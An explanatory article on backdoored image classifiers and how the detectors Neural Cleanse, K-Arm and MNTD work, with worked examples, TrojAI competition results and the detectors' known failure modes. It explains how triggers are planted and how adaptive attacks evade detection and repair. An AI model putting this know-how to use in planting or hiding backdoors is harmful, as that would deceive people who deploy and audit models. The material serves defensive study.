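# Detecting backdoors in image classifiers: how Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and MNTD work and how to compare them

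## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what must a detector decide?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, kinds of traffic sign or people's names. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the network. The network classifies ordinary pictures as well as a clean one does, but returns a class the attacker chose when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor strictly, requiring that the unexpected behaviour appear if and only if the trigger is present. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

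Training a large network is expensive, so developers often pay someone else to do it or download a finished network, which may contain a backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual situation, in which a developer gets a network from a third party and wants to check it for backdoors before building it into a safety-critical system. The detector has only the network and perhaps a few pictures, and must decide whether a trigger exists without having been shown one.

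### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard recipe. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps a small mark on a copy of each, labels the copies as the attack requires, and adds them to the training set. The network is then trained more or less as usual. Its architecture stays the same, so a buyer has no extra component to notice. The backdoor is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

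Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, using a network that reaches 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They used it to make the network misread one digit as another, and tried all 90 combinations. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell a little. On stamped images, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training data.

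They then used photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. All three backdoored networks misclassified more than 90% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

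A buyer can't find the backdoor by testing the network on held-out images, because those images don't contain the trigger. Retraining the network may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

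### The stamping formula

Stamping has a simple mathematical form, which Wang and colleagues write for each pixel as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original pixel value and x′ the new one. The pattern Δ holds the values that the trigger puts there, and the mask m, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger covers that pixel. Take a grey pixel of brightness 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a white pattern value of 255:

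| Mask value m | Calculation | New pixel x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 100 + 0 × 255 | 100 (unchanged) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 | 131 (a faint tint) |
| 1 | 0 × 100 + 1 × 255 | 255 (fully covered) |

The one-pixel MNIST trigger then has a mask of 784 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. A patch's mask contains a block of ones. A faint picture laid over the whole image has a small m everywhere, which *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls a blending attack. Earlier attackers had used only masks of zeros and ones. The values in between matter to the defender because an optimiser can search for a mask that can be adjusted in small steps. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for that reason.

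Some triggers alter the whole image instead of adding a patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that shift a photograph's colours like an Instagram filter, for instance towards sepia, which leaves no small region for a detector to find.

### Which images go where

Backdoors also differ in which images they redirect. A universal backdoor sends triggered images of every class to one target class. A label-specific backdoor affects only one victim class, so a stop sign with the sticker is classified as a speed-limit sign, while a warning sign with the same sticker is still classified as a warning sign. An all-to-all backdoor sends each class to a different one, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. A ten-class model has ten possible targets for a universal backdoor but ninety possible victim-target pairs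 for a label-specific one, so a detector that searches class by class has more possibilities to check in the label-specific case.

The original papers use inconsistent names for these backdoors. Gu and colleagues call the change from digit i to digit j a "single target attack", which is label-specific in the terms used here. Xu and colleagues use the same phrase for a universal backdoor. Reese and colleagues call universal backdoors "global" and label-specific ones "class-conditional". They also show how to keep a backdoor label-specific. The trainer adds the trigger to images of other classes too but leaves those labels correct, so the network can't simply learn to assign the target class to any image with the trigger.

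A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In the four networks that Wang and colleagues backdoored using the BadNets method, the rate was at least 97%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points. Measuring this rate requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have at the start.

### Inspecting the model, its inputs or its data

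A defender can look for a backdoor by searching the training set for stamped images, checking each incoming picture while the model is in use, or examining the trained model itself. *SCR* (2026), a recent example of searching the data, assumes that the defender has the whole training set and controls the training, but a developer who downloaded a finished network has neither the data nor that control. Xu and colleagues add that searching the data misses any attacker who altered the weights directly. Checking inputs avoids that problem but requires extra computation on every picture for as long as the model runs. All the detectors discussed from here on inspect the trained model, which they do once, before deployment.

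A defender may have white-box or black-box access to the model. White-box access includes the model's structure and all its weights. With black-box access, the defender can only submit images and read the probability the model gives to each class.

Model inspection is hard because clean networks can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image computed to fool a trained, clean network, also behave much like triggers from the outside. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that a detector may miss a lightly poisoned network because the backdoor's trace is too weak, and can flag a clean one because a class has unusually strong features of its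 own. A detector therefore has to judge whether someone planted the weakness, as well as find a small change that fools the network.

### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors give each model a score, and a higher score means the model is more suspicious. There are several ways to grade a detector from these scores, and they can give very different results. Suppose a detector gives three clean models scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and three backdoored models scores of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90.

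AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. In the example, this holds for all nine pairs, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. Guessing would give 0.5. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies over its full range. Because AUC covers every threshold, computing it doesn't require choosing one.

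Calculating accuracy requires a threshold above which the detector flags a model as backdoored. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector flags all six models and is correct for three of them, while raising the threshold to 0.72 makes it correct for all six.

Cross-entropy loss treats the score as the probability p that a model is backdoored. The loss is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets ln 2, about 0.693. The example detector ranks the models perfectly but gets 0.631, which is only slightly better. The loss rises steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. For a clean model, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, and a score of 1.0 gives an infinite loss unless the scorer sets a cap.

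Suppose a seventh model scores 0.71. The AUC of 1.0 doesn't determine whether to flag it. The useful threshold of 0.72 came from knowing which of the first six models had backdoors, and it carries over only if the new model resembles them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studies language models, shows how a threshold can fail on models trained differently. Its threshold was the highest score among a set of held-out clean models, and it caught every backdoored model. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false alarms. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed them, but the need for that correction was found only by testing differently trained models.

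The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models in a test set are backdoored, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 models in 1,000 are backdoored, it raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones. The second case is probably closer to real life, since Xu and colleagues expect most of the models that producers supply to be benign.

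### The TrojAI competition

Much of the evidence on these detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built test models and ran a public leaderboard. The first rounds used image classifiers that sort artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons and, later, filters.

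Each round had three sets of models, roughly half of them backdoored. NIST published the training set and said which models were backdoored, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's server, and teams submitted software that ran there without their involvement. NIST also kept back a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly. According to Reese and colleagues, the first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models.

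Under the rules in NIST's *Submission*, software in the image rounds received one model at a time, with a few example images per class, and had to return a single probability that the model was backdoored. It ran without a network connection. A missing answer counted as 0.5, so running out of time worsened a score without ruining it. Shen and colleagues report a limit of 24 hours for the first two rounds, or about 14 minutes per model in round 1 and 10 minutes in round 2. For round 3, Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, announced 288 test models and a limit of 36 hours, or seven and a half minutes per model. Shen and colleagues give 48 hours for that round, so the limit may have changed again later.

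TrojAI Round 1 ranked detectors by average cross-entropy. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the target as 0.3465, half the loss of a detector that always answers 0.5. A detector would reach it by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time. NIST then tested the five submissions that had met the target on a holdout set, and only three met it again. The other two still ranked models fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.895, but their probabilities were too inaccurate to meet the target, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41.

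This kind of gap eventually changed the scoring. Reese and colleagues recount that the programme made AUC its main measure because teams were spending a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities and had learned to clip extreme answers to avoid the worst penalties. AUC was fairer to detectors that rank models well, but it left the choice of threshold to whoever uses them. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality.

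### Two kinds of label, three detectors

TrojAI's training sets include model labels, which a defender ordinarily lacks. A model label records whether a whole network is clean or backdoored, while an image label gives the class of a picture, such as "stop sign". The two are easy to confuse because both are called "labelled data", but a set of labelled images contains no model labels. To get model labels, a defender has to train networks of known status or find someone who has done it, such as NIST.

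The three detectors differ most on this point. Neural Cleanse, from Wang and colleagues, takes each class in turn as a possible target, searches for the smallest trigger that pushes clean images into it, and flags the model if one class needs a far smaller trigger than the rest. K-Arm, from Shen and colleagues, runs the same kind of search but keeps shifting its effort to the classes, or pairs of classes, that look most promising. Both use the suspect model and some clean images with image labels. Only MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), from Xu and colleagues, uses shadow models, which are many small networks that the defender trains, some clean and some with deliberate backdoors. The defender then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm need no model labels to run, but tuning their thresholds on models of known status does use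 model labels.

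## How does Neural Cleanse rebuild a trigger and judge it by its size?

Neural Cleanse is based on the idea that a backdoor creates what Wang and colleagues call a shortcut into the target class. To make a clean network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, an attacker has to change much of the picture, because the network relies on the sign's shape, colour and lettering. In a backdoored network, a small sticker is enough, and if the backdoor is universal, the same sticker works on every other sign too.

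They write the idea as an inequality:

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i), for every class i other than t

Here t is the target class, |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger, and δ(all→t) is the size of the smallest single change that sends images of all classes to t. The first part is almost true by definition. The trigger is itself a change that sends everything to t, so the smallest such change can't be bigger than the trigger. The second part assumes that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice, and that clean classes are much harder to reach. Neural Cleanse can fail when that assumption is wrong or when its search doesn't find the smallest change.

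### Searching for a trigger

For a candidate class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Each x′ is a clean image stamped with that mask and pattern, and f(x′) is the network's output for it. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class t. It is near 0 when the network is sure the stamped image belongs to t. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values over all pixels. A solid 4×4 patch has a norm of 16, and so does a faint mask of 0.2 spread over 80 pixels. The pattern's colours add nothing to the penalty.

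The search adjusts the mask and pattern in many small steps while the network's weights stay fixed. At each step, the Adam optimiser updates both using gradients, which measure how a slight change in each mask or pattern value would affect the objective. Computing these gradients requires white-box access.

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes mask size, and a fixed value can easily be too large or too small. Suppose the network gives a clean class a probability of 0.10 with no mask, and a mask of norm 60 is needed to raise that to 0.99. With λ = 0.01, the large mask has a loss of 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 and the empty mask has a loss of 2.30, so the search returns the large mask. With λ = 0.05, the loss of the large mask rises to 3.01, so the search returns the empty mask, which doesn't change the image at all. If λ is tiny, the penalty is too weak to shrink the mask much.

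Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class. Raising λ shrinks the mask, and lowering it restores the success rate when the mask has become too small. They found that detection didn't depend much on the exact threshold. Mask sizes can be compared across classes because the success rate is roughly the same for each.

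Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class, so a ten-class network yields ten candidate triggers and ten norms, whether or not it has a backdoor. It then tests whether one of the norms is abnormally small.

### The anomaly index

The decision uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take the median of all the norms, measure how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class i is

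index(i) = |norm(i) − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator roughly equal to the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if the class's index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. It flags the network if it flags at least one class.

In an invented network with ten classes, the median norm is 62 and the MAD is 4, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 4 = 5.93.

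| Norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 8.4 |
| 55 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 58 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 61 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 63 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 66 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 13 | 2.2 |

The class with norm 12 has an index far above 2. The class with norm 75 also has an index above 2, but Neural Cleanse ignores it because a large norm means that the class is unusually hard to reach, and a backdoor makes its target class easier to reach. If the norm of 12 were 52 instead, the median and MAD would stay the same, the smallest norm's index would drop to 10 / 5.93 = 1.7, and the network would pass. If Neural Cleanse also counted large norms, the 75 would cause a false alarm.

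The median is useful here because one extreme value hardly moves it. The standard deviation of the ten norms in the table is 16.4, mostly because of the 12 itself, which lies only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That probability applies to a single value, so it doesn't mean 95% confidence that the network has a backdoor. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. A ten-class network has ten chances to produce such a value, so if the norms were independent and normal, about one in five clean networks of that size would have at least one. Real norms may not be independent or normal, so the threshold of 2 is best treated as a convention to check against real networks.

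### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse in 2019 on six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets method, using as the trigger a white square that covered about 1% of the image, in the bottom right corner. These networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from two datasets (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition networks from the inventors of an earlier method, the Trojan Attack. Its triggers are designed to activate particular neurons strongly, and it doesn't need the original training data. The triggers in these two networks covered 7% of the image.

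All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. The result was the same when the search replaced the training set with only half of the test images, which is closer to what a buyer would have. However, very few networks were tested. The two Trojan Attack networks come from the same clean original, so only five different clean networks were tested for false alarms.

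Neural Cleanse was less precise at identifying which class was the target. In four networks it flagged only the true target, but it also flagged one clean class in Trojan Square and 23 clean classes in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem, because the extra classes are easier to reach than the rest and their repair method could patch them while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. Chance under a normal distribution can't fully explain the 23 extra flags. It would put about 29 of the 1,283 classes below the threshold, which is close to 23, but the clean YouTube Face network had none. Neural Cleanse still correctly judged the network with the extra flags to be backdoored, but the defender is left with 24 possible targets.

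### Does the rebuilt trigger match the real one?

The search produces a mask and pattern, which a defender can look at and compare with the original trigger if it is known. The table gives the norms of the real and rebuilt masks. The last column compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most for each trigger. Its value is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either, so 1 would mean that the same neurons matter most for both triggers.

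| Network | Classes | Real norm | Rebuilt norm | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets networks, the rebuilt trigger appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square, though in PubFig its norm was less than a third of the square's. Some shrinkage is inevitable because the penalty removes any pixel that the backdoor doesn't need. The network also may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

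The rebuilt Trojan Attack triggers were in different places, looked different and were far smaller than the originals. Like all the other rebuilt triggers, they still worked more than 97.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that the Trojan Attack's heavy changes to certain neurons make the network respond to a wide range of triggers, and that the search finds the smallest of these. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger, but a repair based on the rebuilt trigger may leave the attacker's trigger working. In Trojan Square, switching off the 30% of neurons most associated with the rebuilt trigger cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

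### Where the size test breaks down

Wang and colleagues also tested their assumptions by changing the trigger. Replacing the white square with one of randomly coloured pixels made no difference to detection, but enlarging the trigger could prevent it. On the traffic signs, which are 32×32 pixels, a white square larger than 14×14 produced a norm similar to those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2. The limit was about 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. Their explanation is that a network with more classes tends to need larger changes to reach a clean class, so a larger trigger can still have an unusually small norm.

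Infecting many classes with separate triggers also weakens the test, because outliers have to be rare. Detection failed on the traffic-sign network once more than 8 of its 43 classes had backdoors. It still worked with up to 3 of 10 classes infected on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. In an extreme version of the invented example, where the five smallest norms are all 12, the median would fall to 37.5, halfway between the two groups, and each infected class would have an index of only 0.67. An all-to-all backdoor, which makes every class a target, weakens this kind of test even more.

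In these experiments, the search still worked, but the comparison between classes failed. On the traffic signs, the search rebuilt the right trigger for every infected class, and all of those triggers were smaller than those rebuilt for clean classes. The rebuilt triggers also looked much like the originals, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect them by eye.

Label-specific backdoors need a different search because their triggers work only on images of certain classes. Wang and colleagues ran one search for each pair of victim and target classes, using only images of the victim class, and found a backdoor they had planted for one pair of MNIST classes. Searching every pair multiplies the computation by roughly the number of classes.

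### The cost of searching every class

Even the ordinary search is slow when there are many classes. For YouTube Face it took an average of 14.6 seconds per class on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. A full search of the larger Trojan Attack networks could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the first few steps of a search find an approximate trigger and that most of the remaining steps only refine it. As a shortcut, they search all classes briefly and rank them by norm after each step. They stop when more than 50 of the 100 classes with the smallest norms remain in that group from one step to the next, for ten steps in a row. They then continue the full search only for those 100 classes, plus another 100 picked at random to estimate the median and MAD.

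On YouTube Face, the brief search took 35 minutes and the rest took 44 minutes, or 1.3 hours in total. The shortcut flagged the true target with an index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search. It also wrongly flagged 9 classes. The shortcut relies on the target rising into the top 100 early, which Reese and colleagues show doesn't always happen.

### Why it can't work with two classes

The anomaly index cannot detect a backdoor in a network with only two classes, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. Let a and b be the two norms, with a smaller than b.

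- The median is (a + b)/2.
- Both norms lie the same distance from it, (b − a)/2.
- The median of two equal distances is that same distance, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2.
- The index is (b − a)/2 divided by 1.4826 × (b − a)/2, which is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

With only two classes, the norms cancel out of the anomaly index. A network with trigger norms of 3 and 300 gets the same index as one with norms of 60 and 61, and Neural Cleanse flags neither.

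With three classes, the cancellation no longer occurs, but there are still too few clean classes to show how much norms normally vary. For example, norms of 50, 60 and 62 have a median of 60 and a MAD of 2. The smallest therefore gets an index of 3.4, and Neural Cleanse flags the network even though none of the norms looks suspicious.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, keep the search but replace the comparison between classes with a measure called expected transferability (ET). To test whether class 1 is a target, they find a small change to each clean class 0 image that flips it to class 1. They then apply that change to the other class 0 images and count how many also flip, repeating from random starting points until no new images flip. The average share that flips is the class's ET. In a backdoored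 network, the smallest change for each image tends towards the trigger, which also works on the other images, whereas in a clean network a change made for one image usually fails on another.

The method flags a class when ET is above one half, and that threshold has a mathematical basis. For two random images from the same class, let B be the probability that each one's change flips the other and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer works in one direction only, and by symmetry either direction is equally likely. So

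ET = B + ½(1 − B − N) = ½ + ½(B − N)

ET is therefore above one half exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer. Since the algebra doesn't guarantee that clean networks stay below one half, Xiang and colleagues rely on earlier results about how hard it is to fool a network on several images with one change, and on their own checks with pairs of images from six clean networks.

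They tested the method with Neural Cleanse's own search, 20 clean images per class and patch triggers. It caught 103 of 105 backdoored two-class networks, including every target class, and passed 131 of 145 clean ones. Plain mask norms also separated target classes from clean ones fairly well within a single dataset, but the best cut-off changed with the image size. To set it, a defender would have needed networks already known to be clean or backdoored. ET used a cut-off of one half throughout. ET also judges each class on its own, which avoids the problem of many infected classes hiding one another.

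### Deeper networks

The second weakness that Qiu and colleagues report is harder to explain. They trained one clean and one backdoored network for each combination of four large architectures (VGG19, ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152) and two datasets, the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The triggers were a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, which should suit Neural Cleanse well, and they worked more than 99% of the time.

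Neural Cleanse correctly distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, it flagged both VGG19 networks and both ResNet101 networks as backdoored. In the other five pairs, it flagged neither network. The rebuilt triggers looked more like features of the target class than like the real trigger, especially in the deeper networks.

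Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover. Depth can't be the full explanation, because Neural Cleanse also failed on the traffic signs with VGG19, which has only 19 layers, far fewer than the other three networks. The experiment also used only one pair per combination, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern would hold after retraining. It does show that Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is small, simple and almost always successful.

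### Local minima, and repairing the network first

Neural Cleanse's search can also fail by producing a trigger that works perfectly but that nobody planted. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, trace this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most images even when it has no backdoor. The search scores these the same way as a real trigger, so it can settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the trigger rebuilt for a clean class looked like an aeroplane, and the network's output was "aeroplane".

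Their remedy, calibrated trigger inversion, starts by making a repaired copy of the suspect model. They fine-tune the copy on a small set of trusted, labelled images. The training keeps the copy's weights close to the original's and preserves its accuracy, while pushing its internal representation of each class away from the original's. They hope this disrupts the backdoor and leaves the ordinary weaknesses mostly intact.

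The search then looks for a change that makes the suspect model output the candidate class while the repaired copy still gives the correct answer. A planted trigger should fool only the suspect model, while an ordinary adversarial pattern should fool both and so do badly on this objective. Each class's score is the difference in success rates between the two networks, and the model's score is the highest of these. The score no longer depends on the size of the change, which helps with triggers such as reflections that alter a large area.

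Lukas and Kerschbaum compared Neural Cleanse with their own method, calibrated inversion, on BadNets-style patches while varying the number of poisoned images. Calibrated inversion had a higher AUC at every level, and more effective backdoors were generally easier to find. With 5 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, the trigger worked 69% of the time and calibrated inversion had an AUC of 0.56, little better than guessing. With 20, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80.

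Across six kinds of attack, calibrated inversion had modest AUCs of 0.65 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it scored at least 0.95 on four of the six attacks but only 0.63 and 0.55 on the other two. The ImageNet figures are rough because training takes a lot of compute, so each setting had only three networks.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also observed that Neural Cleanse detects backdoors more easily in larger models, although the triggers it rebuilds from them are less faithful. This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, but the two studies varied different things. Qiu and colleagues made networks deeper while keeping the images small and the classes few, whereas the larger models in *Pick your Poison* came with larger images and many more classes. More classes help the outlier test because it can compare a thousand norms instead of ten.

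Repair assumes that a clean network lies close to the backdoored one, but an attacker who controls training can make that untrue. Lukas and Kerschbaum built such an attack by concentrating the backdoor in a random subset of the weights. The trigger still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's AUC was no more than 0.66. Someone buying a finished network faces this kind of attacker, since the seller controlled the training.

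### What later detectors have kept

Most of the later methods keep Neural Cleanse's basic plan of rebuilding a candidate trigger and checking whether it looks planted. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds. The details of the inversion method evidently matter a great deal. In the programme's first four image rounds, inversion methods from Purdue University had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92, while those from Indiana University had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 in the three rounds for which Reese and colleagues list them.

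Some methods changed what counts as a plausible trigger. TopoTrigger, which Reese and colleagues describe, penalises masks made of many separate pieces, since real patches are usually in one piece. It also produces several different candidates per search, in case the first fails. It replaces the anomaly index with a classifier based on the shape and colour of the rebuilt triggers. This classifier has to be trained on networks already known to be clean or backdoored, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. UNICORN lets the search alter a transformed version of the image as well as its pixels, to cover triggers that no patch can imitate.

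Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, show that the original size penalty can fail badly. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text, after a paid provider had adapted it to a customer's task. They tested four attacks, including BadCLIP, whose trigger is an invisible change to the entire image. A penalty on the mask's total size favours large changes to a few pixels over a faint change to the whole image, so it steers the search away from triggers like BadCLIP's. Across 50 models, their adaptation of Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

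Their own detector had an AUC of 0.973 and classified 47 of the 50 correctly. It still searches class by class and uses a default threshold of 2, but instead of the mask penalty, it lets each pixel change by at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It compares classes by how often their rebuilt triggers work and how low the loss gets. The search can use unlabelled images unrelated to the task, and 1,000 were enough.

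Reese and colleagues describe an adapted attack, GRASP, which trains a backdoor so that the network's gradients near triggered images no longer lead a search to the trigger. The backdoor still works as well as before.

Newer detectors have also shortened each search. The detector by Jindal and colleagues takes 32 steps per class, a single pass through its images. It still runs all 32 steps for each of the 50 candidate classes, though at most a few are likely to be targets.

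## How does K-Arm choose which classes to search for a trigger?

K-Arm uses almost the same search as Neural Cleanse but adds a way to divide limited time among many candidates. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) lists it among several detectors built on Neural Cleanse.

Checking for universal backdoors takes one search per class, and checking for label-specific ones takes one per victim-target pair, so a network with N classes has N + N(N − 1) = N² possible searches. Shen and colleagues call each search an arm. A network with 5 classes has 25 arms, one with 23 classes has 529, and one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a million. When Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a 23-class network from round 2 of the TrojAI competition, it hadn't finished after 15 hours. The time limit in that round was about ten minutes, which is just over one second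 for each of the 529 arms.

### Why choosing early can lose the target

To save time, Neural Cleanse can search briefly for a trigger in every class and then drop most of the classes. This misses the backdoor if the true target's trigger is still large when the classes are dropped. Shen and colleagues tried this on a 14-class TrojAI network with a universal backdoor, searching every class for ten steps and keeping the five with the smallest triggers. The target class was dropped because its trigger was still much larger than most of the others.

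K-Arm's developers tracked how the true target's trigger ranked by size in 100 backdoored networks from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short warm-up, it was the smallest in only 60–70% of the networks. With more searching, that share rose to about 90%. A longer warm-up for every class would help, but the length needed differed between rounds, and a warm-up long enough for all of them would take hundreds of passes through the images for every arm.

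ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, narrows its search by choosing neurons instead of classes. It raises the activations of neurons while the network processes clean images, and checks whether the output switches consistently to one class. It then searches for a trigger that strongly activates the most suspicious neurons. This avoids a separate search for each pair of classes, but it works only if the right neuron is on the shortlist. In one round 1 network, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, and ABS searched only the top ten.

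### Giving each arm a turn

After each short stretch of searching, K-Arm chooses which class to search next. The idea comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. To avoid wasting money on bad machines, the gambler needs to favor those that have paid best so far, but still try the others sometimes in case one is better.

Each arm starts with two warm-up turns. In each turn, the optimiser continues that arm's search until it finds a trigger that is smaller than the arm's previous one and works on at least 99% of the clean images. If it hasn't found one after 10 passes through the images (epochs), the turn ends in failure. The images come from every class except the target for a universal arm, and from only the victim class for a label-specific arm.

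After the warm-up, K-Arm gives out turns one at a time. With probability 0.7, the turn goes to the arm with the highest score, and with probability 0.3 it goes to an arm picked at random. Researchers call this rule ε-greedy, where ε is the probability of a random pick. The score should favour arms whose triggers are shrinking quickly or are already small:

score = (S₁ − S) / T + β / S

S₁ is the size of the arm's first working trigger, S is the size of its current one, T is the total time spent on the arm, and β is a constant equal to 100,000. As in Neural Cleanse, the size of a trigger is the sum of its mask values.

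Shen and colleagues print the first term as (S − S₁) / T in both the preprint and the conference version, but the sign is almost certainly a mistake. The term is negative whenever a trigger shrinks, so the printed formula would penalise the progress that they say the score rewards.

Suppose that in 30 seconds, arm A's trigger has shrunk from 5,000 to 2,000 and arm B's from 1,200 to 1,000.

| Arm | Shrinkage per second | β / size | Score | Score as printed |
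|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 / 30 = 100 | 50 | 150 | −50 |
| B | 200 / 30 = 6.7 | 100 | 106.7 | 93.3 |

With the corrected score, K-Arm chooses A next, although A's trigger is twice as large as B's. It would choose B if it chose by trigger size alone or used the printed formula.

A loses its lead if it then makes little progress. If its trigger has only shrunk to 1,900 after 90 seconds, its score is 3,100 / 90 + 100,000 / 1,900, or about 87, and B gets the next turn. If the trigger has instead shrunk to 500 in that time, A's score is 50 + 200 = 250. Most of that score now comes from the size term, which matters more as shrinkage slows.

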